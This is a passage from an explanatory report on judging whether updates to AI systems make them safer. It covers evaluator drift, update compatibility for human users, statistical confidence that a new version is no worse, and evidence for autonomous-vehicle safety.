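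A test result can stop holding within about a month, even when the model version is supposed to stay fixed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-4o evaluated AI agents that adapt themselves. In May, eight runs showed a strong effect, with an average strength of about 1.2. In June, eight runs with the same procedure and the same dated model name showed no effect. The researchers conclude that OpenAI must have changed the model without saying so. That is possible, but they had no direct evidence of it. A score of exactly zero in every run could also mean that something else had broken, such as the way their software read the model's answers.

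### What users have learned about the old version

An update that improves an AI system can also make people worse at using it. Suppose a radiologist has worked for a year with the old version in the table of 1,000 cases and has learned to recognise the 100 cases it gets wrong, perhaps because they all show patients with metal implants. The radiologist reads those 100 without the model's help and makes 10 mistakes. On the other 900, the radiologist accepts the model's answer, which is always right, so together they make 10 errors.

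After the update, the radiologist works as before. There are still 10 mistakes among the 100 implant cases, but the radiologist now also accepts 30 wrong answers among the other 900. The errors that reach patients have therefore risen from 10 to 40, even though the model's own errors have fallen from 100 to 60.

Gagan Bansal and colleagues showed this effect in a 2019 experiment. People recruited online did a simple classification task with advice from an AI system and learned from experience when to trust it. After an update that made the system more accurate but introduced new kinds of error, the people and the system together did worse. The researchers also found that ordinary retraining produced such errors on real data about criminal reoffending, hospital deaths and credit risk. They proposed measuring an update's *compatibility*, the share of the old version's correct answers that the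 new version also gets right. In the example, compatibility is 870 out of 900, or 96.7%.

Consistency between versions can be useful even when both are wrong. Echterhoff and colleagues point out that users may have learned to work around a model's mistakes. If a model always confuses two drugs with similar names, a pharmacist will check for that. If a new version confuses a different pair instead, it is no less accurate, but the pharmacist is still checking for the old mistake and may miss the new one.

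Ferrario and Hatherley describe several reasons why users may fail to adjust to an update. The company may never have recorded what changed, or may have recorded it in a technical document that a doctor has no time to open during an emergency. A doctor who does read the document may be unable to use it, because they can't tell from a line about retrained weights which patients need a second look. Ferrario and Hatherley also note that two hospitals may run different versions of the same product, so a doctor who moves between them could learn habits in one that are unsafe in the other.

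A study of the old version in use carries over to the new one less well than a test of the model alone, because it measures what clinicians and software achieve together, as the Kenyan trials and the Swedish mammography trial did. After an update, the software may be as good as before, but the clinicians' habits may no longer suit it. A hospital could reduce the risk by showing staff examples of new errors before the switch and having them check more of the model's answers for the first few weeks.

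### What would justify high confidence in an update

For common errors, testers can estimate φ with fairly little work by running both versions on the same new cases. If the task has only two possible answers, an expert needs to check only the cases on which the versions disagree. In the table of 1,000 cases, these are the 70 improvements and 30 regressions. An assessor who started with no opinion about which version was better would be more than 99.9% confident that the new one fails no more often. With a tenth as many cases, and so 7 improvements and 3 regressions, the assessor would be only about 89% confident.

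The earlier conditions on random sampling and repeated runs still apply. This φ also weights all errors equally. If the 70 improvements are better-worded reports and the 30 regressions are missed tumours, the update has made the system more dangerous, so testers need a separate comparison for each serious kind of error.

Fatal crashes are too rare to compare the versions directly, since human drivers would cause less than one death on average in 69 million miles. Engineers have to compare the versions on more frequent events, such as near misses in a simulator. Salako and Muhammad recommend logging each decision of a car's safety monitor, together with the software version and the data it received. Engineers could then replay the same situations with the new version, although they would still have to estimate what would have happened wherever the new version acts differently.

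Zhao and colleagues warn against one popular substitute, the rate at which test drivers take over from the car. Drivers sometimes take over when there is no danger, and sometimes miss a danger but avoid a crash by luck. As the car improves, they may also trust it more and pay less attention, so the rate can fall because they miss more dangers.

They also warn against relying on a trend. Even if a system has become safer over many updates, the latest one may have made it less safe, and the trend will not show this until failures occur. GPT-5.5 improved on its predecessor in all three of Xu and Wu's tests, but the next version did worse in two of them. An assessor with no other information who used Littlewood and Strigini's rule for past successes would need 98 earlier updates, each known to be no worse than the one before, to reach a φ of 99%.

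Limiting what an update can affect is more promising. Suppose a simple, separately verified emergency brake provides most of a car's safety. If an update doesn't change the brake, an assessor has good reason to expect the death rate to stay low. But the update may change which dangers the brake has to deal with. A brake that works well for obstacles ahead won't help much if the new software starts misjudging traffic from the side.

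Zhao and colleagues suggest building libraries of regression tests, running large numbers of simulated miles before each release, and restricting how the system may learn. They accept that nobody yet has a sound argument that every update to a learning system makes it safer. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer templates for such an argument. An assessor would have to show separately that the planned change is suitable and that engineers have built and installed it correctly, and would list the reasons for doubting each claim. For example, a retrained model might pass every test and then fail in use because a technician installed the wrong file.

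Regulators could also check whether companies' confidence in their updates is realistic. A company would state its φ before each release, and independent reviewers would later judge whether the new version was worse on errors common enough to count. Suppose a company claimed 99% for each of 50 updates and three were worse. If the 99% were accurate, three or more updates would be worse only about 1.4% of the time, so the claim would be hard to believe. The regulator could then use a lower φ for the company's next update and require more new evidence.
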